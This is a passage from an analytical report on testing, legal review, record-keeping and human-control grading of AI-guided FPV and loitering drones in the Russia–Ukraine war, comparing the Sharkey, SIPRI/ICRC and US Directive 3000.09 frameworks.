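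A hit may also do little damage. *Modeling the Lethality* describes data from Ukrainian special operators suggesting that it takes 10 to 15 FPV drones to disable a heavily protected Russian armoured vehicle.

The TFL-1 results are the most specific, but the samples are tiny. Ten hits out of ten in the trial are consistent with a true hit rate as low as about 70 percent, and ten out of twenty in combat are consistent with anything from about 27 to 73 percent. Even so, if the module had worked equally well in both settings, a gap this large in the trial's favour would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Combat was probably harder, and a buyer who saw only the trial would have expected too much of the module in combat.

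Newer reports add little. Trench Art argued in July 2026 that guidance software had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, but gave no hit rate. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported in 2026 that the software could make a novice pilot four times as effective, but did not name the source of the data.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Human control requires knowing the wrong-target rate, which is how often a drone strikes something other than what its operator marked. The hit rate doesn't show this. Suppose two modules each hit the marked truck in 80 of 100 attacks. One module's 20 failures all end in empty fields, while five of the other's are strikes on other vehicles. Only the first would be reasonable to use on a road with civilian traffic.

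Wrong-target strikes can increase along with the hit rate. Suppose that out of 100 drones flown by hand, 15 hit the target, 84 crash harmlessly and one hits the wrong vehicle. With guidance software, 75 hit the target, 22 crash harmlessly and three hit the wrong vehicle. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because software that keeps a drone flying after it loses its link gives it more chances to hit something, including the wrong target.

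In this example, the software makes each launch three times as likely to end in a wrong-target strike. But to destroy 75 trucks by hand, the army would have to launch 500 drones, and five of those drones would hit the wrong vehicle. The software therefore reduces the harm if the army destroys the same number of trucks as before, but increases it if the army launches the same number of drones. Anyone reporting a wrong-target rate needs to say whether it is per launch or per target destroyed.

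Developers can measure mistakes of this kind. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. Ukraine's defence ministry also keeps a separate set of images, including camouflaged tanks and tanks under netting, to check how often its recognition software mistakes something else for a target. But a false-positive rate for single images doesn't measure how often attacks hit the wrong target, because a detector examines hundreds of frames during one approach, and a brief mistake in one of them may have no effect or may move the lock to something else.

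### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer tests a module 300 times and it never strikes anything except the marked target. Those tests would not prove that it will never strike anything else.

If the true wrong-target rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 tests in a row without a wrong target would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So 300 clean tests give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the approximate limit at this confidence level. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

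A rate just below 1 percent would allow up to 1,000 wrong-target strikes in 100,000. At KSE's estimate of 30,000 to 45,000 FPV strikes a month, Ukraine carries out 100,000 in two to three months, though many of those drones have no guidance software. If all 50,000 guided drones that Germany is financing completed an attack, the same limit would allow up to 500 wrong-target strikes. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't distinguish a module that never makes this mistake from one that makes it once in 150 attacks.

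The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the attacks. If only 30 of the 300 took place over snow, the limit for snow is nearly 10 percent. A test can reveal a wrong-target strike only if there is a wrong target to hit. The demonstrations that journalists have described, with an old car alone in a field, can show whether a drone reaches its target, but they reveal little about whether it would stay on that target if a similar car drove past.

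A useful trial would put similar vehicles side by side, move the target under trees, and cut the drone's link to its operator at different distances. At about $500 a drone, 3,000 tests that each destroyed one would cost $1.5 million. The tests would cost much less if the drones turned away just before impact. The cost is modest for an army that buys millions of drones, but harder to justify when the software will be different next month.

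### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose the developer releases a new version every month and tests each one 25 times without a wrong target. After a year it has 300 clean tests. If the updates changed so little that all the versions behave alike, those tests still show that the wrong-target rate is below about 1 percent. If the updates changed enough that each version has to be judged separately, 25 clean tests show only that a version's rate is below about 11 percent.

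After some updates, almost all the earlier test evidence still applies. Translating a menu shouldn't affect what the drone hits, although someone should check that the programmers changed nothing else. For a change to the tracker, engineers can replay recorded attacks through the old and new versions and compare where each puts the lock. If the positions match in every frame of thousands of recordings, most of the old test results still apply.

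Replaying recordings can't fully test a new version of the software, however, because the video shows only what the camera recorded while the old version was steering. If the new version had turned the drone slightly to the left, the camera would have recorded a different scene. Simulators can fill part of this gap, but the new version still needs some real flights.

Retraining a detector is the hardest case, because new training pictures can change how it responds to unrelated objects. A detector retrained to find tanks under a new kind of netting may also start mistaking market stalls for tanks. Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian developers often tailor the training data to one sector of the front and one type of drone, and that even the camera matters. Test results for one sector's version may therefore be a poor guide to how another sector's version will perform.

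Test results can become outdated even if the software is never updated. A module tested in June faces different scenes in December, after snow has fallen and the enemy has built new decoys. Retraining it for those scenes can make the drone safer but leave its users with less evidence of how safe it is.

### Testing and approval in practice

Ukraine gets new weapons to soldiers quickly. The government accelerator Brave1 funds developers and connects them with military units that can test their products. The defence ministry then codifies the products. In the first nine months of 2024, the ministry approved 140 drone designs and configurations for use, about one every two days.

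Units also do much of their own testing. In Velhan's account, a front-line unit ordered a first batch of TFL-1 modules after a demonstration, flew its ten trials and ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100 and tried them in combat. The defence ministry has certified the module, and around 20 brigades were using it when Velhan wrote.

KSE describes the cycle as development, combat testing, modification and further combat testing. The cycle continues with new kinds of machine. On 2 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that the 429th Achilles Brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tested a ground robot's autonomous navigation during a combat mission.

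Combat tests expose drones to the jamming, smoke and improvised armour at the front, which no test range can reproduce. But they put anyone near the target at risk, and the crew often can't tell afterwards why a drone failed. A developer who hears that ten out of twenty drones missed needs to know whether those ten hit trees or the wrong vehicles.

Codification doesn't guarantee that a guidance module will behave predictably. CSIS reports that the ministry has begun to codify these modules as separate components, with guidelines for fitting and using them, which speeds up purchases, but CSIS mentions no maximum wrong-target rate. A module's behaviour also depends on the drone that carries it. ZIR's kit needs manual adjustment for each new type of drone, and the whole process can take up to a month. TFL-1 has three modes (manual tracking, AI targeting, and a neural network for use against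 armoured targets), and good results in one are weak evidence about the others.

The weapon keeps changing after approval, partly through field updates like those Jajcay described. One of Molloy's interviewees said that FPV drones' hardware, software, circuit boards and frequencies had all changed within a year. A new frequency probably doesn't directly affect the target lock, but it can change when the radio link fails, and therefore how long the drone flies unsupervised.

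Much less is known about Russia. The Tyuvik went from its first showing to announced serial production in 11 months, according to dates from the Institute for the Study of War. This suggests that it moved into production fairly quickly, but doesn't show what tests it had to pass. Russia has published no account of how it approves guidance software or whether lawyers review updates. Investigators report recovering software from Russian drones, which may show what a version could do but not who approved it.

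### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that it applies in peacetime as well as in war. Russia, Ukraine and Britain are all parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

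The article leaves the procedure to each state. The ICRC reads it as implicitly requiring states to set up internal review procedures, but its *Review of new weapons* notes that only a few countries are known to have formal ones. States also rarely publish the results, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a weapon has passed a review.

Lawyers have several ways to decide whether an update requires another review. The broadest test, in an ICRC factsheet, applies Article 36 to any weapon modified after its first review. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* describes the ICRC's position more narrowly, as requiring a new review if the modification affects the weapon's use. The ICRC's online casebook includes existing weapons if a modification alters their function, but it also lists, without that condition, weapons modified after passing a review. A reviewer could also ask only whether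 the update might change the original legal conclusion.

These answers differ on which ordinary updates to a target-lock module need a new review. An update that lets the drone search for another truck after losing the first needs one under all of them, because the software can now select a target. A translated menu would need one only under the broadest answer.

It is harder to say whether retraining a detector calls for a new legal review. The retrained detector may make different mistakes, and those mistakes determine whom the drone endangers. But its function is still to recognise tanks, so a lawyer could reasonably say that nothing relevant has changed. If a review is due whenever an update could change the reviewers' conclusion, they would need test results to decide whether to hold one.

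The broadest view would in theory protect civilians best, but it would require about 50 reviews a year for a module that changes weekly. Lawyers with that workload would soon approve updates without examining them properly. The narrower view is manageable but could allow years of retraining without anyone reviewing the weapon again.

A workable compromise would be to review the updating process together with the weapon. Reviewers could approve certain kinds of change in advance, along with the tests that every new version must pass. The developer would need a new review if an update added a type of target, changed what the drone does after losing a lock, or failed a test. This relies on developers to classify their updates honestly, and it doesn't cover changes that a technician makes in a workshop near the front. It would still catch the changes that matter most for control. Some proposals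 for grading drones by software version use similar reasoning.

Reviewers must also consider how an army expects to use the weapon. A module that passed a review for attacks on vehicles in open country may need another review before a unit uses it in a town, even if its software has not changed.

### The American rules on modified weapons

The US directive is more specific about testing. Its 2012 version required "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic trials. The directive also requires tests of any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to make sure the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. For software, these include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to check that what used to work still does. If a change creates a new operating state, that state needs its own tests.

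The testing requirements in the 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. An American drone with target lock would therefore have to meet them, even though it would not normally need the two senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either or both reviews in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A country fighting off an invasion could plausibly claim such a need for every drone it buys.

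The reviews also don't apply to early research, including field experiments. This exemption makes sense when experiments take place on a test range, years before fielding. In Ukraine, a unit may carry out the experiment on a real target, so there is no clear point where research ends and use begins.

Small Wars Journal argues that military institutions never allowed for weapons whose capabilities could expand greatly through a software update a week after purchase. The rules do cover modifications, but regression tests and legal reviews take time and trained staff, and a small company that updates its software every week may have little of either.

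Britain is still working out its policy on machine vision for lock-on and the last phase of attacks by expendable strike drones. In 2026 an MP asked the Ministry of Defence what progress it had made on the technology. According to George Allison in the UK Defence Journal, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, replied that the department was still exploring it and that "policy development is ongoing", in consultation with its lawyers. Pollard didn't say what a drone would have to demonstrate before British forces could use it. Meanwhile, Forces News reports that Britain is funding an AI centre inside Ukraine's defence ministry.

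### The records that accountability needs

After a drone strikes the wrong vehicle, an investigator needs more than a video of the explosion to tell whether the pilot made a bad decision, the software had a fault, or someone gave an approval they should not have given.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Where it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Which tests apply, and whether the drone could search for a new target | A log that the crew saves before launch |
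| Operating mode | Whether the pilot or the software was steering | The pilot's screen recording, if the mode appears on it |
| Who marked the target, and the image they marked | Who made the decision, and what they could see | The crew's log and the pilot's recording |
| Time of link loss | How long nobody could intervene | The pilot's equipment |
| Video of the impact | What the drone struck | A second drone, if one was watching |

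Since the drone's own computer rarely survives, most of these records must be kept elsewhere. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video. The risk is greatest for a drone that flies without a link from launch. With target lock, the crew can record everything until the link is lost, including the moment the pilot marked the target.

Ukraine already has much of the equipment for this. Its VEZHA system streams drone video to several people at once, and they log events such as a destroyed vehicle, with screenshots and a position on a digital map. Ukraine gathered 228 years' worth of footage in 2024, according to Forces News. Video alone doesn't show which software version a drone was running, but a unit could use the PIN step on modules such as VGI-9 to record that version and which crew switched on the targeting function.

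Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it from a captured drone, but the encryption also keeps independent investigators from examining it after a disputed strike. A government could get around this by keeping a copy of every version it approves and letting a trusted investigator test it.

Incentives affect which videos people keep. Ukraine rewards units for results that it can verify on video, according to DroneXL (2026), so crews have a good reason to have a second drone film the impact. But a crew gets no reward for submitting a video of its drone hitting a farmer's van, and may face serious consequences if it does.

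Better records would also help with testing, because the front produces far more attacks than any test range. If reviewers examined 3,000 filmed attacks by one software version and found no wrong-target strikes, they could put the upper limit on the wrong-target rate at about 0.1 percent for attacks like those. They would have to choose the attacks at random from all launches, including the failures. The sample would still omit attacks without a second drone overhead, where a wrong-target strike is most likely to go unnoticed.

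## Grading five drone configurations

The six questions drawn from the frameworks can be put to five configurations:

- an FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand to impact, over a fibre-optic cable
- an FPV drone with target lock and a radio link
- an FPV drone whose software boxes possible targets for the pilot to tap
- a 2026 Lancet with object recognition, in an unknown mode
- a drone with no radio link, sent to an area to find a type of object

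Grades depend on the target and its surroundings, so all five configurations attack a military truck in daylight, on a road behind the front that civilians also use. Pilots who lock onto or tap the target do so when the drone is 500 metres away. A jammer cuts the radio links 200 metres from the truck, so an FPV drone travelling at 25 metres a second flies the last eight seconds on its own.

### The grades

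The grades are original to this reference. "Not met" means the evidence shows that something the question requires is missing, while "unknown" means nobody has published an answer, though one may exist. The grades are based on what a drone's makers designed it to do, so a lock that accidentally jumps to another truck counts against predictability, not against the pilot's choice of target.

| Question | Flown by hand | Target lock | Suggested targets | Lancet, mode unknown | Finds a type of object |
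|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the target? | Met: the pilot picks the truck and steers into it. | Met: the pilot marks the truck. | Partly met: the pilot chooses, but only among objects the software has boxed. | Unknown: ZALA says an operator confirms, but the weapon may be able to skip this step. | Not met: people choose "truck" and the software chooses which one. |
| What does that person know? | Met: the pilot can keep checking until impact, and a navigator usually has a second view. | Partly met: at 500 metres the truck is a few pixels long, and a person beside it may not show. | Partly met: the view is the same, and the box may discourage a second look. | Partly met: the operator has live video, but nobody has published how often the labels are wrong. | Not met: nobody sees the truck before the strike. |
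| What limits apply to target type, area and time? | Met: the drone can hit only what the pilot steers into. | Partly met: the drone attacks one object, but follows it wherever it drives. | Partly met: as for target lock, and some detectors also box civilian cars. | Unknown: the crews' orders are secret. | Partly met: someone sets the area and the list, but civilians drive trucks too. |
| Can anyone intervene? | Met: until about the last second. | Partly met: not in the last eight seconds. | Partly met: not in the last eight seconds. | Partly met: only while the link lasts. | Not met: there is no link. |
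| How predictable is the weapon? | Partly met: no software can move the aim, but nobody publishes how often pilots hit the wrong object. | Unknown: published hit rates leave out wrong-target strikes. | Unknown: as for target lock, and retraining can change what gets a box. | Unknown: one lock moved to debris in 2024, and there are no results for current software. | Not met: its users can't tell which truck it will hit. |
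| Is there a record that would let others hold someone to account? | Partly met: video can run to impact, but the crew may not keep it. | Partly met: the video shows the lock, then stops with the link. | Partly met: a log can show the tap, but not whether the pilot checked. | Unknown: nobody outside knows whether crews log confirmations. | Not met: at most, the launch settings survive. |

Adding these grades into a single score would be a mistake, because a perfect record of an attack doesn't make up for a pilot who didn't know what the drone was about to hit.

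The hand-flown drone gets better grades than the locked one mainly because of distance and jamming. If the pilot locked on from 100 metres and the link held, the two drones' grades for knowledge and intervention would be nearly the same. The Lancet is the hardest to place because four of its six grades are unknown. A buyer should count those unknowns against the weapon, which puts it close to the drone that finds its own target, but documented strikes alone put it nearer the drone with suggested targets.

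### How the framework changes the result

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) turns the requirements of Level 1 into five conditions for meaningful control. One is that the person takes an active mental part in the attack. The hand-flown drone is at Level 1 and can meet all five, although a pilot with four seconds to look at a truck can barely deliberate. The locked drone also starts at Level 1, because a person thinks about the target before the attack. But it fails two of the conditions in the last eight seconds, when the pilot can neither notice a change nor abort.

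When the software suggests targets, the level depends on how many it boxes on the screen. If it boxes several trucks, the pilot chooses from a list, which is Level 2. If it boxes only one, the pilot approves a suggestion, which is Level 3, and Sharkey considers that unacceptable. Sharkey's concern is automation bias. A lone truck in the open is the easiest target to check, but a single box looks much more like an answer than five boxes do. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at Level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

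The Lancet is at Level 2 or 3 if ZALA's description is right, but at Level 5 if it can skip confirmation. The drone that finds its own target is also at Level 5. So by Sharkey's standard, only the hand-flown drone can pass, and only if its pilot has enough time.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, leads to a less strict result for the locked drone. Its general requirement is that the user must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects where it is used and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. Whether the locked drone meets this requirement depends more on the road than on the software. The crew can be reasonably certain about the last eight seconds if a reconnaissance drone has just shown that the next kilometre is empty, but not if there are buses on the road.

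When the software suggests targets, the result depends on the pilot, so two drones with the same module and software could be graded differently. SIPRI would treat the drone as remote-controlled if the pilot's deliberation about the target is "adequate and meaningful". If the pilot merely rubber-stamps the suggestion, the drone is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

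The drone that finds its own target would meet the criteria better over a trench line without civilians than over this road. But a suitable area wouldn't be enough by itself. SIPRI and the ICRC concluded that in all foreseeable situations armies would have to combine limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision. With landmines, for example, armies relied on fences and warning signs because nobody can supervise a mine. These failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

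SIPRI also cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to oversee unmanned vehicles safely:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads, and the extra person is a safety officer. By this count, an FPV drone with one warhead needs three people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the actual number at three to six, including the pilot, someone watching sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander, although the engineer's job is mostly done before launch. A group of seven V2Us would need 15 people, but without a link, no one can operate them once they are in the air.

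Directive 3000.09 is the most permissive of the three. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. The hand-flown drone falls outside the directive. The drones with target lock and suggested targets are semi-autonomous, so they need realistic tests but no senior review. Officials must still document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

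An American Lancet would need both senior reviews if its makers intended any of its modes to select targets. The drone that finds its own target would also need both reviews, but it could pass them. The reviewers would check, among other things, that its design and planned use account for risks to things that aren't targets. The directive could therefore allow into service a weapon that Sharkey would reject regardless of its test results.

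### An update that adds reacquisition

The maker of the target-lock module could release an update that makes the drone search for another truck and attack it if the lock breaks. The drone would look the same, and the pilot would mark a truck as before.

Two grades in the table fall. The grade for "Who fixes the target?" drops from met to partly met, because the pilot's choice of target now lasts only until the drone loses its lock. The grade for limits drops from partly met to not met, because the drone may attack any truck it can find and nobody has set a search area.

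Whether the limits deserve "not met" depends on how far from the lost truck the software lets the drone search. With five civilian trucks per square kilometre, a search radius of 300 metres would take in an average of 1.4 civilian trucks. A radius of 50 metres would take in an average of 0.04, or about one for every 25 broken locks. Trucks cluster on roads, so the real figures would be higher there, but a short enough radius would still keep the grade at partly met.

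The other four grades stay the same, but the problems behind some of them get worse. The pilot's recording still ends when the link fails, and the software may now choose a new target after that. Predictability was already unknown, and although the developer may have had private test results for the old version, those don't cover the new search.

The change is much larger under the other frameworks. The drone moves from Level 1 to Level 5 on Sharkey's scale once the lock breaks. SIPRI's requirement also becomes harder to meet, because the crew has to know about everything within the search radius that looks like a truck.

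The drone now counts as having an autonomous mode under the American directive, so both senior reviews would normally apply. Testers would also have to examine the new searching state and the transitions into and out of it. The Department of Defense allows for repeating operational tests of the whole weapon when such transitions change.

Attacking in a different place can also change the grades, even with the same software. If the original drone, without the update, attacks a truck parked in an empty field that a reconnaissance crew has just checked, its grade for limits rises to "met" because there is nothing else for it to hit. The crew also knows much more about who is nearby.

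### The case against frameworks built for legacy systems

The frameworks' authors had legacy systems in mind, such as Harpy and Phalanx. One could argue from this that their frameworks can't grade the drones in Ukraine at all:

1. The frameworks grade a named weapon, such as Harpy or the Lancet.
2. Software in the field changes faster than anyone can assess it.
3. Outsiders can't see which mode a crew used.
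4. So any grade is either outdated or unfounded.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about speed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Watts and Bode published their catalogue entry on the Lancet in April 2023. Within a year, Lancet videos had started showing a lock display, stopped showing it, and started showing vehicle names. Ten years passed between versions of the American directive. A module updated weekly would go through more than 500 versions in that time.

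Not all the frameworks grade a named weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control the law would require for each use. If an update changes how a drone carries out its tasks, a different rule may therefore apply. In their 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes left open whether control should apply to the technology or to the wider situation, and noted that Article 36 wanted it over individual attacks. SIPRI and the ICRC also consider the specific attack most important.

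The complaint is fairer to make about catalogues, which have to list weapons by name, and about purchasing reviews. But even the American reviews don't approve a named weapon permanently. An approval no longer covers an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures become substantially different. The American directive doesn't define "substantially", however, and this limit works only if someone notices the change.

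Legacy systems were less fixed than the argument implies. The Patriot has gone through several major upgrades since the 1980s. SIPRI notes that air defence systems let their supervisors exert different degrees of control depending on the circumstances, so one could never tell from the name "Patriot" alone how much control people had over a particular launch. Still, the Patriot changed more slowly than these drones do, and its crews couldn't receive a retrained detector every month.

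The American directive treats fast reprogramming partly as a safety feature. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that engineers can change its software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement makes sense because a module that keeps locking onto buses needs a fix within days, but each fix also makes the earlier tests less informative.

Some criteria don't depend on the software version. Late-2025 V2Us had no modems, so nobody could intervene after launch. An investigator can also ask what a crew knew about the road, what area its orders allowed and whether it kept a recording, without examining the software. The version matters most for predictability and for whether the drone may choose a new target after losing the first.

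The premise that outsiders can't tell which mode a crew will use is mostly true, and the Lancet shows how much this matters. But Bode and Watts had the same doubt about Harpy, so software updates didn't create the problem. Secrecy limits outsiders who apply the frameworks more than it limits the frameworks themselves. A commander, a military lawyer or a government buying drones can find out the mode, and they are best placed to act on the answer.

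The conclusion therefore holds for a grade attached only to a drone's name, but not for a dated grade of one configuration in one kind of attack. The claim that "the Lancet is under human control" was never well founded, and neither was its opposite. Even for a single configuration, predictability remains a serious weakness, because a developer who releases a new version every month may never test any version enough to know how often it hits the wrong target.

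A different criticism, from CSIS, is that definitions of autonomous weapons still focus on the munition, when the decision may be made in the software that assigns targets to many drones. Grading configurations doesn't address this. The hand-flown drone gets the best grades in the table, but its pilot may be flying to a position that such software picked from thousands of detections. If the pilot assumes that someone else has already checked the target, a grade of "met" is too generous. An assessor would have to trace the target back to the person or software that first proposed it.

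### The objection from national survival

Ukraine didn't choose this war, and it is short of soldiers. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and a wounded soldier can wait one to three days for evacuation. Ukrainian leaders want drone operators off the battlefield because Russia hunts them. Someone in Kyiv might understandably consider a framework written in Geneva or Stockholm inessential.

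Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told Brizard that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. He is probably right about what countries will do, but breaking a rule in desperation doesn't show that they ought to be free of it. To show that, one would have to argue that the harm the criteria do to a defending country outweighs the protection they provide.

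Some of the criteria are easy to meet. Saving the software version before launch takes seconds, and setting a search radius requires no additional people. Neither step prevents a drone from hitting a Russian truck. The criteria also protect mainly Ukrainians, because Ukraine is fighting largely on its own territory. If a drone over occupied Zaporizhzhia region selects the wrong truck, the driver is quite likely to be a Ukrainian civilian.

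Human control also serves an army's own interests. SIPRI and the ICRC list the safety of its troops and the success of its operations among the reasons for human control, because software can't follow changing tactics or strategy. Both armies in Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone set to find a type of vehicle could easily attack its own side.

An exception for survival would also be hard to confine to Ukraine. Almost any government at war can say it is fighting for its existence, and Russia's already does. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer embedded with drone units, describes a "race to the bottom" in which soldiers wear civilian clothes to avoid drones while targeting software struggles to tell combatants from civilians. Each problem makes the other worse. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose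 who dies* (2026) warns that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

The objection does count against Sharkey's conditions. Requiring a pilot to watch every attack until impact would keep more pilots within reach of Russian drones and rule out strikes too deep behind the front for a cable or radio link to reach. A country in Ukraine's position can reasonably reject this requirement if it compensates with tighter limits on what the drone may attack and where.

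The American waiver for urgent military need is a rough model, because it leaves in place the directive's requirements to test the weapon and design it for appropriate human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants such waivers kept rare. They are unlikely to be rare in a country under invasion, so the requirements that a waiver leaves in place matter more.

### Proposed repairs

Grading configurations instead of weapons follows from the analysis above. The closest published proposal, from The Cipher Brief, is for modular autonomy packages that a government can certify, update and reuse. Grading configurations would be difficult because there could be so many. CSIS says Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone. If 40 of them carried guidance modules with three modes and monthly updates, there would be 1,440 configurations to grade each year, or about four a day.

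To manage this, assessors could group configurations by what the drone does after it loses its lock or its link, and regrade a drone only when an update moves it to another group. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme, describes an ICRC meeting in Kyiv on 15 April 2026. Legal advisers, soldiers and engineers there discussed the underlying problem of how states can review weapons that many different people develop and modify.

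The analysis also implies that grades should expire. NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, is a partial precedent. According to CSIS, it ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. That schedule covers the rules but not the approvals of particular weapons.

A grade should probably expire when something relevant changes, such as the detector, the drone's response to a lost lock or the kind of place where a unit uses it. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because snow and new decoys can make a grade obsolete without any update to the drone. Three months would roughly match the seasons. But busy assessors might renew every grade automatically, and the date would then give false reassurance.

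Disclosing what a drone does after it loses its link would settle more of the unknowns than disclosing any other single fact. Bode and Watts asked states to release more technical detail about how people control loitering munitions, and Human Rights Watch asked for transparent American reviews. This analysis supports a narrower request, asking makers whether a drone continues to the marked object, breaks off or searches for another target when it loses its link.

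Armies have a good reason to keep some of this secret. If Russian crews knew that a drone aborts its attack after eight seconds without contact, they could place their jammers farther from the target. But a state could disclose which of these things the drone does and withhold the timings.

Compulsory disclosure looks unlikely for now. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that US and Russian resistance had put even the UN group's September text in doubt before its adoption. Buyers have more leverage because they could make disclosure a condition of the contract, as Germany could for the 50,000 guided drones it is paying for. A false statement would also carry some risk of exposure, since the enemy can recover and examine unexploded drones.

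The Cipher Brief recommends tying funding to robust logging and post-incident review, and the American directive requires protection against tampering and technology that staff can audit. The analysis supports combining these into a tamper-resistant log for each launch. Each entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an entry later would break the sequence. The crew would have to keep the log on the ground.

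A crew can also discard an unfavorable log. Numbering every launch and sending a copy of each log to another unit would reveal missing logs, but even a complete log would end when the link to the drone is lost.
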